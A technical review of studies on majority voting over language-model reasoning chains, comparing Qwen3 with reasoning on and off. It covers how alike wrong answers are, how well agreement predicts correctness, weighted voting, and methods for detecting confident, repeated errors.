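In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes its reasoning between a pair of tags and then answers. To switch reasoning off, the software starts the response with an empty pair of tags, and the model goes straight to its answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one set of weights supports both modes. Alibaba trained the 32B model (32 billion parameters) on examples of long reasoning, then with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, then on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on general tasks. The 8B model instead learned both modes by imitating larger Qwen3 models, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also notes.

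Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models in both modes on 1,171 problems, with eight chains per problem. The problems came from MATH-500, the AIME, the AMC (an easier American competition), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Althoubi also tested two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason at length, and two Gemma-3 models, which don't, on the same problems. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, there were eight models and 74,944 chains.

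Each Qwen3 pair compares one model with reasoning on and off, using the same question prompt, sampling settings and grading program, so differences in size or training data can't explain the results. But the sampling settings suit the model better with reasoning on. For its own tests without reasoning, Alibaba used a slightly higher temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random), a narrower choice of tokens and a penalty on repetition.

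The Qwen3 models also write out working when reasoning is off. They averaged about 1,400 tokens per chain in that mode and 6,300 with reasoning on, and the 8B model wrote about 5,000 tokens per AIME problem even with reasoning off. The experiment therefore compares long reasoning with shorter working, and provides little evidence about single-answer sampling.

### The collision index

To measure how alike the wrong answers are, Althoubi used the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the chains on one question are the same. If n chains are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

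collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers.

Suppose three of eight chains are right and five are wrong. If the wrong answers split 2, 1, 1, 1, the index is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the right answer wins the vote with three chains. If the wrong answers split 4 and 1, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and a wrong answer wins with four chains.

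The success rate is 0.375 in both cases, but the most common answer has a vote share of 0.375 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. If the model declined whenever the vote share was below 0.45, it would decline the question that the vote gets right and answer the one it gets wrong. In the extreme case, all eight chains give the same wrong answer, which Tan and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error.

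### Wrong answers coincide more often

The table gives the average collision index over problems with at least two wrong chains.

| Benchmark | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

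The index is higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133, though four of the differences have 95% intervals that include zero. The comparisons aren't independent, because both models answered the same problems, so it is safer to read the result as two models that each show the same pattern on five benchmarks. If the comparisons were independent and reasoning had no effect, all ten would favour reasoning about once in a thousand tries.

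The two modes also contribute different problems to these averages. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong chains on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it, and those 25 might contain more tempting mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had at least two wrong chains. The index was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Althoubi dropped the tenth, AMC at 32B, which had shown the largest difference in the table, because it had only seven such problems. The matched samples are small, with 28 problems or fewer in each mathematics comparison, and only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, so the main evidence is the consistent direction of the difference.

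Wrong answers to the same question tend to match even without long reasoning. If errors on GPQA Diamond were spread randomly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers to a question would match a third of the time. They match far more often than that in both modes. A fixed preference for one option letter could produce some of this clustering, but it can't easily explain why the same model's errors cluster more with reasoning on.

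On the mathematics sets, Althoubi also counted the distinct answers each mode produced. The 8B model gave 339 on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This count is weaker evidence than the collision index, because a more accurate model produces fewer distinct wrong answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

The other models mostly fit the pattern. Althoubi predicted that reasoning models would have an index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and the others an index below it, and this held for all eight. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings on each benchmark. Del and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss-20b's two reasoning settings is consistent with this pattern. But in Althoubi's study, only Qwen3 provides a comparison at fixed weights, and the index is coarse with eight chains because a problem with two wrong chains can only score 0 or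 1. Althoubi is the study's only author and released the data on each chain so that others can recompute the results.

### Fewer problems where the vote is at risk

Reasoning also has an opposing effect, in that it leaves fewer problems in what Althoubi calls the "danger zone", where fewer than half of a problem's chains are right (three or fewer out of eight). Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems in this zone is 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction.

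The AIME accounts for much of this drop. With reasoning on, the 8B model's danger zone on the AIME shrinks from 79.8% of problems to 17.0%. Without the AIME, the average would fall by a factor of about two. On GPQA Diamond, reasoning shrinks the danger zone by a factor of only 1.4, and a third of the problems are still in it for the 8B model.

Among these problems, the spread of wrong answers matters only where one to four of the eight chains are right. With five or more right, the right answer always wins the vote, and with none right, it can't win. Reasoning makes the vote more likely to fail on problems in the one-to-four range, but it also leaves fewer of them. Althoubi argues that these effects roughly cancel, so voting improves accuracy by about the same amount with reasoning on or off.

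| MATH-500 | One chain | Vote of eight | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% |
| 8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% |
| 32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% |
| 32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% |

On MATH-500, voting adds more than three times as many points with reasoning off as with it on. But the model also makes about three times as many errors before voting when reasoning is off, so voting removes nearly the same share of errors in both modes. This similarity is specific to MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the other models' errors.

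Any loss of accuracy is probably small, because most of the gain from voting comes from problems where most chains are already right. When six of eight chains are right, a single chain fails a quarter of the time but the vote succeeds. When some but fewer than half of the chains were right, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Even for the reasoning model with the most such problems (107), it would change only about five of 1,171 answers.

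Having fewer errors and having more concentrated errors affect declining differently. Suppose the vote is wrong on 40 of 100 questions without reasoning and on 15 with it, and that 80% of right answers clear the vote-share threshold in either mode. If errors are more concentrated with reasoning, a larger share of them will clear the threshold too, say 60% with reasoning and 30% without.

| Illustration, per 100 questions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective risk |
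|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 48 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning on | 68 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The system with reasoning is better on both measures, but the decline rule catches only 6 of its 15 errors, compared with 28 of 40 without reasoning. Althoubi did not test a decline threshold, so the size of this trade-off in practice is unknown.

### Agreement as a confidence signal

If reasoning concentrates errors, agreement should separate right answers from wrong ones less well when reasoning is on, and the AUROC of agreement is indeed lower then. Althoubi calls MATH-500 "in domain" because it was used to fit the confidence scores that need fitting, and combines the other four benchmarks as "out of domain".

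| AUROC of agreement | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, in domain | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| 8B, out of domain | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| 32B, in domain | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| 32B, out of domain | 0.830 | 0.893 |

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the in-domain figure depends on very few errors. With reasoning on, the 8B model's vote is wrong on only 18 of the 500 MATH-500 problems.

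Pooling also favours the mode without reasoning. In that mode, the 8B model's accuracy ranges from 19% on the AIME to 76% on MMLU-Pro. Many of the right-wrong pairs used to compute the AUROC therefore match a right MMLU-Pro answer with a wrong AIME answer, which is easy to spot because its votes are scattered. With reasoning on, accuracy varies less between benchmarks, so there are fewer of these easy pairs.

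Agreement is a better signal without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks. The gap is clear on MMLU-Pro, where the 8B model's AUROC is 0.723 with reasoning and 0.852 without. There is almost no gap on GPQA Diamond, at 0.742 against 0.735 for the 8B model and 0.773 against 0.772 for the 32B model. When Althoubi averaged over all eight models, the reasoning models were very slightly ahead. There is good evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but weaker evidence that it makes agreement a worse guide to which answers to trust.

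These AUROCs are higher than the averages of 0.71 to 0.79 that Del and colleagues found for vote share from eight chains, partly because the tasks differ. MATH-500 has open-ended answers, so wrong chains can give many different answers, while most of Del and colleagues' questions are multiple choice. Pooling four benchmarks also raises the out-of-domain AUROC, whereas Del and colleagues computed an AUROC for each set and averaged them. On GPQA Diamond, which both studies used, the results are close. Althoubi's four reasoning models score between 0.742 and 0.800, and Del and colleagues' three average 0.754.

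Studies of free-text answers also use grading that is more error-prone than Althoubi's exact matching. Ding reported rank correlations between agreement and correctness, which are not on the same scale as an AUROC.

### The ceiling that lucky guesses impose

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are guesses, and no score based on the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derived a limit on the AUROC from this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so

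K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one. It would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time, since every wrong answer is an unlucky guess. A fraction K/a of the right answers are known and (1 − K)c/a are lucky, so the highest possible AUROC is

ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B has an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond after Althoubi removes responses that match no option. With four options, c is 0.25, so K ≈ 0.181. About 53% of the model's right answers are then lucky guesses, which puts the ceiling on AUROC at 0.47 + 0.265 ≈ 0.735. Its agreement AUROC of 0.605 is still weak, but the ceiling accounts for part of the gap between that score and 1.

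The ceiling rises with accuracy and with the number of options. On GPQA Diamond, it is 0.927 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it is between 0.98 and 0.99 for all eight models, so guessing explains little of the ranking error on that benchmark. The AUROC was at least 0.094 below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark.

The formula assumes that a model never does worse than chance on a question. A tempting wrong option can push it below chance, and then the model must get more answers right without guessing than the formula estimates from its accuracy, so the true ceiling is higher. Even so, on a four-option test, each lucky guess comes with about three unlucky ones that a decline rule can't distinguish from it, so a system that keeps the lucky guesses also accepts about three times as many errors.

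### Weighting votes by confidence

If several chains make the same mistake, a system might still avoid it by giving more weight to chains that look more reliable. Althoubi tried seven ways of setting the weights. Six used a single signal, such as the length of the chain or the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six. Althoubi tested them with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 settings.

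No weighted vote beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. For example, if five chains end in 42 and three in 44, then 44 wins the weighted vote only if the average weight of its three chains is more than 5/3 that of the other five. Where the two methods differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so a small benefit is possible, but too few answers changed for the tests to detect one.

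Fu and colleagues also found no average gain from weighting, using far larger votes. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, they averaged 83.0% accuracy with 512 chains, whether they counted votes equally or weighted them by average token confidence. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the chains raised the average to 83.9%, but on one set of competition problems it cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%. Althoubi's null result applies only to weighting, since that study did not test discarding chains.

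Weighted voting has produced small gains elsewhere. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and weighted each sample's vote by it. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, accuracy was 79.05%, compared with 78.59% for a plain vote. Choosing the most confident sample did worse, at 77.75%. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cuts chains short, has the model complete them again, and weights answers by whether they return. This can recover a right answer that loses the plain vote, but it requires generating more text.

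A signal can separate right answers from wrong ones across questions and still be useless for weighting chains. In Althoubi's tests, chain length alone had an AUROC of at least 0.84 on MATH-500 for every model, mainly because harder problems produce longer chains. But a weight has to distinguish between chains on the same question, where the difficulty is constant.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question and recorded the margin by which its chosen option letter outscored the next best. Across all questions, this margin exceeded a high cutoff about six percentage points more often for right answers than for wrong ones, but there was no clear difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

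Deciding when to decline means choosing which questions to answer, so the same signals could still help with it even though weighted voting with them failed. But Althoubi's six signals added little beyond agreement for this purpose. The fitted combination raised the average AUROC by 0.012 across all five benchmarks, but did not raise it across the four it wasn't fitted on. The six signals did not include stated confidence, which Del and colleagues successfully combined with vote share.

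The fitted scores were also less reliable as probabilities when applied to another model family. A combination fitted on Gemma-3 ranked Olmo-3's answers almost as well as one fitted on Olmo-3, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.870. But the average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy was 0.343 for the Gemma-3 combination and 0.097 for the Olmo-3 one. A decline threshold chosen for one model family could therefore give a very different error rate in another.

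In the combination fitted for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the final answer counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. One possible explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer during a long chain, so the probability shows how firmly it committed to that answer. This is tentative, because each weight comes from a single fit and depends on the other five signals. The reversal did not occur at 32B.

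### A possible cause in reinforcement learning

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrows a model's range of reasoning. They collected solutions to 235 AIME questions from several models, kept those with the right final answer and combined these into a tree, merging steps with the same meaning. The tree branches wherever a solution can continue in different ways.

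They then fine-tuned two base models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on another model's reasoning chains and compared each before and after reinforcement learning. At 200 points in the trees, they sampled 128 continuations from each version and grouped them by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model produced on average 2.3 fewer distinct continuations and the Gemma model 8.0 fewer. The share of the most common continuation rose by 3.3 percentage points for Qwen and 7.0 for Gemma.

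The same training made the models better at recovering from mistakes. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step into a solution, the Qwen model reached the right answer 5.5 percentage points more often after reinforcement learning. A model's reasoning can therefore narrow while its accuracy rises, as happened in Althoubi's comparison. But the trees contain only solutions that reached the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong final answers become more alike.

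*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closer because it counts different final answers. Reinforcement learning reduced their number even on questions the model had not solved, which suggests that the tendency to settle on one answer spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. But the effect varies with the training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K in one series of models, but slightly increased diversity on most tasks in a series trained to reason.

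Reinforcement learning also can't fully explain the difference between Qwen3's two modes, since both use the same weights. Its effect would have to appear mainly when the model reasons at length. The 8B model shows the same pattern but learned by imitating its teachers, so it would have had to inherit the effect from them. Alternatively, the cause may be that the model discards candidate answers within long chains, as Del and colleagues describe. Testing these explanations separately would require a model with both modes and no reinforcement learning in its own training or its teachers'.

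## When high agreement is wrong on science and mathematics questions

If a model gives the same wrong answer on most of its samples, a decline rule based on vote share accepts that answer. Ding measured how often this happens on hard questions, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. The largest of the three models gave the most consistent answers, but when at least 80% of its samples matched on a GPQA Diamond question, the answer was wrong almost half the time.

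None of these models had been trained to write long chains of reasoning, although the prompt in one condition asked for step-by-step working. The error rates may therefore not carry over to reasoning-trained models.

### Answering when 80% of samples agree

Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course collected the samples. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME, drawing 50 samples per question from each set-up. One group compared gpt-4.1-nano with the larger gpt-4.1-mini, another ran gpt-4.1-mini with and without an instruction to reason first, and a third compared gpt-4.1-mini with the full gpt-4.1.

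Ding computed the rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was correct. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and rises as higher vote shares more reliably accompany correct answers. The correlations ranged from 0.20, for gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, to 0.59, for gpt-4.1-mini on the AIME. They were higher on the AIME in every set-up, probably because its answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong samples are less likely to agree.

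These correlations can be put on the same scale as the earlier AUROCs. If a fraction p of the answers are right and no two vote shares tie, a correlation of ρ corresponds to

AUROC = 0.5 + ρ / (2√(3p(1 − p))).

For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, ρ is 0.20 and p is 0.48, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. For gpt-4.1-mini with prompted reasoning, the AUROC is about 0.72. Ties make the true values somewhat lower. Althoubi's four reasoning models all had higher AUROCs on the same benchmark, so agreement may predict correctness better for models trained to reason, although the two studies also differ in many other ways.

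The table shows results on GPQA Diamond when the system answers only if the vote share is at least 0.8. The first two rows cover one set of questions, and the last two cover another.

| Set-up | Error rate with no declining | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 0.59 | 39% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted reasoning | 42% | 0.59 | 28% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 0.62 | 36% |
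| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 0.77 | 48% |

Out of 100 results, gpt-4.1 passes the threshold on 77 and gets about 37 of those wrong. The rule declines the other 23, of which about 15 were wrong and 8 right, so it lowers the error rate only from about 52% to 48%. On the same questions, gpt-4.1-mini gives about as many right answers (40) but only 22 wrong ones, so nearly all the extra answers from gpt-4.1 are wrong.

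Prompted reasoning lowers the rule's selective risk from 39% to 28%, while coverage stays at 0.59. Part of the drop comes from higher accuracy, and Ding found only borderline evidence that reasoning improved the correlation itself.

Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, and even a 28% error rate is too high for that penalty. With prompted reasoning, gpt-4.1-mini would lose an average of 0.4 points per answer. The full gpt-4.1 would lose 1.4 points.

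### How far to trust the student runs

The provenance of the data is weak because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding also warns that some GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make some right answers look like confident errors.

To check the main result, Ding reran gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 48 of the GPQA questions, with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. Both models got 48% right, but gpt-4.1 reached a vote share of 0.8 on 81% of the questions and gpt-4.1-mini on 63%. So gpt-4.1's higher agreement without higher accuracy is probably real. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement also ranks gpt-4.1's answers less well than gpt-4.1-mini's, since the two models' correlations of 0.35 and 0.41 could easily differ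 by chance.

Ding tested whether samples agree on an option's content or only on its position. He put the options for 48 questions in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. The majority answer had the same content in all the orders for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. When all samples use the same order, they can therefore be unanimous partly because of that order. Shuffling the options separately for each sample would turn some of that false agreement into disagreement.

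Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A fixed preference for certain letters can't easily explain the drop, because each letter was the right answer to 12 of the 48 questions in the original order. The confidence intervals overlap, so it may be partly due to chance.

Ding also sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models ten times per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model. Ding could not turn off these models' internal reasoning, so this is the part of the study closest to reasoning models. But it covers only 48 questions, and Ding could not control the temperature. Opus also got only 58% of the questions right, about the same as the much smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B in the experiments on sampling cost. That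 is surprisingly low for a frontier model, and a reason to treat its error rate with caution.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Taking more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of its samples and a particular wrong answer on 50%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is right only a few per cent of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, voting would raise accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%.

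Bahuguna compared voting with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

The two results are compatible because many of the losses are small. If a model finds the right answer in one sample out of 20, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most five percentage points. Gains are rarer but can reach 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Voting does hurt accuracy on most questions for these models, but this is mostly another way of saying that their most common answer is usually wrong.

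For a decline rule, the more important finding is how accuracy varies with vote share.

| Vote share | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Majority answer right | Llama-3-8B: questions | Majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Answering only in the top band would give Qwen a coverage of 0.30 and a selective risk of 47.5%. Llama would have a coverage of 0.18 and a selective risk of 71%, slightly worse than if it answered everything. Llama got 10 of the 35 answers in this band right, which is too small a sample to show that high agreement predicts errors, but there is no evidence that it predicts correct answers either. Llama's accuracy on this benchmark is also close to chance, so any confidence score could do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

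Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to stop sampling. If at least 75% of the first eight samples matched, the system accepted their answer. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. This reduced the average number of samples to about 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but it did not make the answers more reliable. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples.

An attempt to repeat the experiment on reasoning models failed for practical reasons. One model was unavailable from the hosting service, another finished only 65% of its answers within 16,384 tokens, and a third produced no answers within 4,096. Althoubi's comparison suggests that voting would hurt on a smaller proportion of questions for reasoning models, because reasoning greatly reduced the number of questions that a model mostly got wrong.

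### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, test for self-consistent errors with 16 responses. The first response uses the most probable token at each step, and the other 15 are random samples at a fairly low temperature of 0.5. An error is self-consistent if the first response is wrong and a separate language model judges that all 16 have the same meaning.

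Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Checking agreement therefore detects a smaller share of larger models' errors. These were ordinary models that gave short answers, so the results don't show the effect of long reasoning.

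The team then tested methods for detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46.

Much of that fall follows from the definition, because if all the samples for every wrong answer agree, no score based on agreement can rank those answers below the right ones. The results for methods that don't use agreement are more informative. Detection based on the probability of the model's own text fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Detection with a probe, a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors are harder to detect with any of these methods, but the model's internal activations still hold some information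 that the vote lacks.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found the same weakness in much stronger models. The study tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and calculations based on company accounts. It measured agreement across altered versions of each question, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered options, rather than across repeated samples of one prompt. Of the 23,170 results, 8.7% were wrong, but 60% of those errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 78% of these high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

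If the models declined to answer whenever agreement fell below 0.8, they would still answer 90% of questions, and the error rate would fall from 8.7% to 5.8%. They would withhold 801 of 2,014 wrong answers, along with 1,577 right ones. Requiring perfect agreement would remove hardly any more errors. The rule misses most errors here, as it does for gpt-4.1, but the answers it accepts are far less likely to be wrong because these models make fewer mistakes to begin with.

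Rewording questions exposes some errors that a high score on a single attempt hides. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every try and every version in a family.

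That gap is encouraging for agreement as a signal. All five models scored 100% when the test required only some success within each family, so their failures were often intermittent, and intermittent failures can show up as disagreement. But the result doesn't establish how often these models repeat a mistake in science or mathematics, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose starting questions that some model had got wrong at least once in four tries, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

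### Consulting a second model

One possible repair is to bring in a model that makes different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first probe:

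combined score = (1 − w) × first model's probe + w × second model's probe.

They chose the weight w on validation questions. The table shows the AUROC on self-consistent errors in SciQ, with both probes trained on SciQ.

| Model that answered | Its own probe | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.747 | 0.812 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.773 | 0.855 |

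The gains were between 0.05 and 0.10 when the probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on SciQ. The method needs labelled examples and access to both models' activations, which rules out most commercial models.

With a large second model, the first probe becomes almost unnecessary. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight on the second model was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1 for Qwen2.5-72B. Much of the benefit may therefore come from consulting a more knowledgeable model. If so, a system that can run the larger model might do better using its answers directly.

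Other evidence suggests that models share more errors than the 9.6% figure implies. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 GPQA questions they both got wrong. Chance would produce about 5 matches, given how often each model picked each letter. The figures were 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 for Opus, although the Opus result could be due to chance. Some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys. All four models got the same 6 of the 46 questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose D where the key gives B.

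The percentages measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model would get right. Ding's comparison covers only questions that both models got wrong, and with four options there are only three possible wrong answers.

Ding's counts also allow a rough test of a simpler rule, answering only when both models have the same majority answer. The gpt-4.1 model agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). With Opus as the second model, 6 of the shared answers were wrong, a selective risk of 21% to 27%. With Sonnet or Haiku, 10 were wrong, a risk of 34% to 45%. The rule does better than relying on gpt-4.1's own agreement, but Sonnet alone was wrong on only 20% of the answers where its vote share was at least 0.8.

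The two stronger models in the finance study also shared many errors. Zhang and colleagues calculated that independent errors would produce about 45 shared mistakes on the 4,264 items both models answered. The models shared 282, and on 159 of these both were consistent across versions. The calculation implies that each model got roughly 440 items wrong, so about two-thirds of one model's errors were also errors for the other. Differences in difficulty would produce some of this overlap even without shared misconceptions, but the overlap makes a second model less useful as a check whatever its cause.

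Adding more models won't catch every error either. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed on 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. The benchmark doesn't report whether they gave the same wrong answers. If their answers to an item differed, comparing them would still reveal a problem, but looking for one model that answered correctly would not.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

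Chains can reach the same answer through incompatible reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses these inconsistencies to look for errors that a vote misses. In its example, most of a model's samples answer "New York City" to a question, but the chains contradict one another about the facts supporting that answer.

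Their method, RACE, takes one main chain and five sampled ones. A small model first condenses each chain to the steps that support its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the sampled chains contradict the steps of the main chain, with more weight on the steps that matter most to the answer
- how much the final answers vary
- how poorly the main chain's reasoning predicts the sampled answers
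- how many of the names and other specific items in the full chain are missing from the condensed version, as a sign of speculation

A higher total means a more doubtful answer. Wang, Su and colleagues tested RACE on six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with four sets of factual questions. RACE had a higher AUROC than every competing method in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, where semantic entropy scored 80.3 and RACE scored 77.4.

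The chains need to be condensed before they are compared. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, comparing the full chains gave AUROCs between 54 and 66. Comparing condensed chains raised the range to between 75 and 80 on the five models tested that way, slightly better than measuring only how much the answers varied. RACE adds a modest amount of time. In a timing test on one 8B model, the whole procedure took 46.2 seconds on average, compared with 30.9 for a single response, and most of the increase came from generating the extra samples in parallel.

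None of the test sets covers science or mathematics, and the main chains had a limit of 2,048 tokens. Contradictions may also be harder to interpret in a long mathematical chain. Two valid proofs can use different variables or cases, and a program that compares individual steps might wrongly count these differences as disagreement.

The gains are also averages over all questions, including many on which the answers already differ. RACE should help most when chains make different mistakes but happen to reach the same answer, which can easily happen with four options. If every chain misreads the question in the same way or starts from the same false belief, their reasoning will agree too. A second model can catch such an error only if it doesn't share the belief. To measure what either method adds to the vote, researchers would need to test it only on questions where every chain gives the same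 answer.

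## Longer reasoning and confident errors on questions of fact

Extra reasoning helps on a competition problem because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. But it won't supply a fact the model didn't store during training, such as who won a minor award in 2010. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found that with extra reasoning, several models declined factual questions less often and gave more wrong answers.

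### More reasoning, fewer refusals

Zhao and colleagues ran 14 reasoning models, without search or other tools, on three sets of questions. SimpleQA asks for single, often obscure facts. FACTS Parametric covers things that real users look up, and FRAMES requires combining several facts. Depending on the model, the team lengthened the reasoning by raising an effort setting or a token budget, or by adding "Wait" each time the model was about to stop. A second model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of these grades by hand and disagreed with two.

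The team prompted 12 of the models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions under that instruction, so the team left it out for those two. Even without it, GPT-5 mini declined 37% of the SimpleQA questions at low effort.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high on SimpleQA increased wrong answers, as a share of all questions, by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, and by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. These models wrote at least eight times as much reasoning at the high setting, but their accuracy changed little. The new errors mostly replaced refusals rather than right answers. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong only at high effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort, and the figure was above 85% on the other two benchmarks.

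The figures for GPT-5 suggest that roughly one in five of the additional answers it gave at higher effort was right. At low effort it got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that its F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the answered ones, stayed near 52% as effort rose. If wrong answers rose by nine percentage points and the F-score barely moved, right answers can have risen by only two or three points. Under Chow's rule, the model should give such answers only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the reward for a right one.

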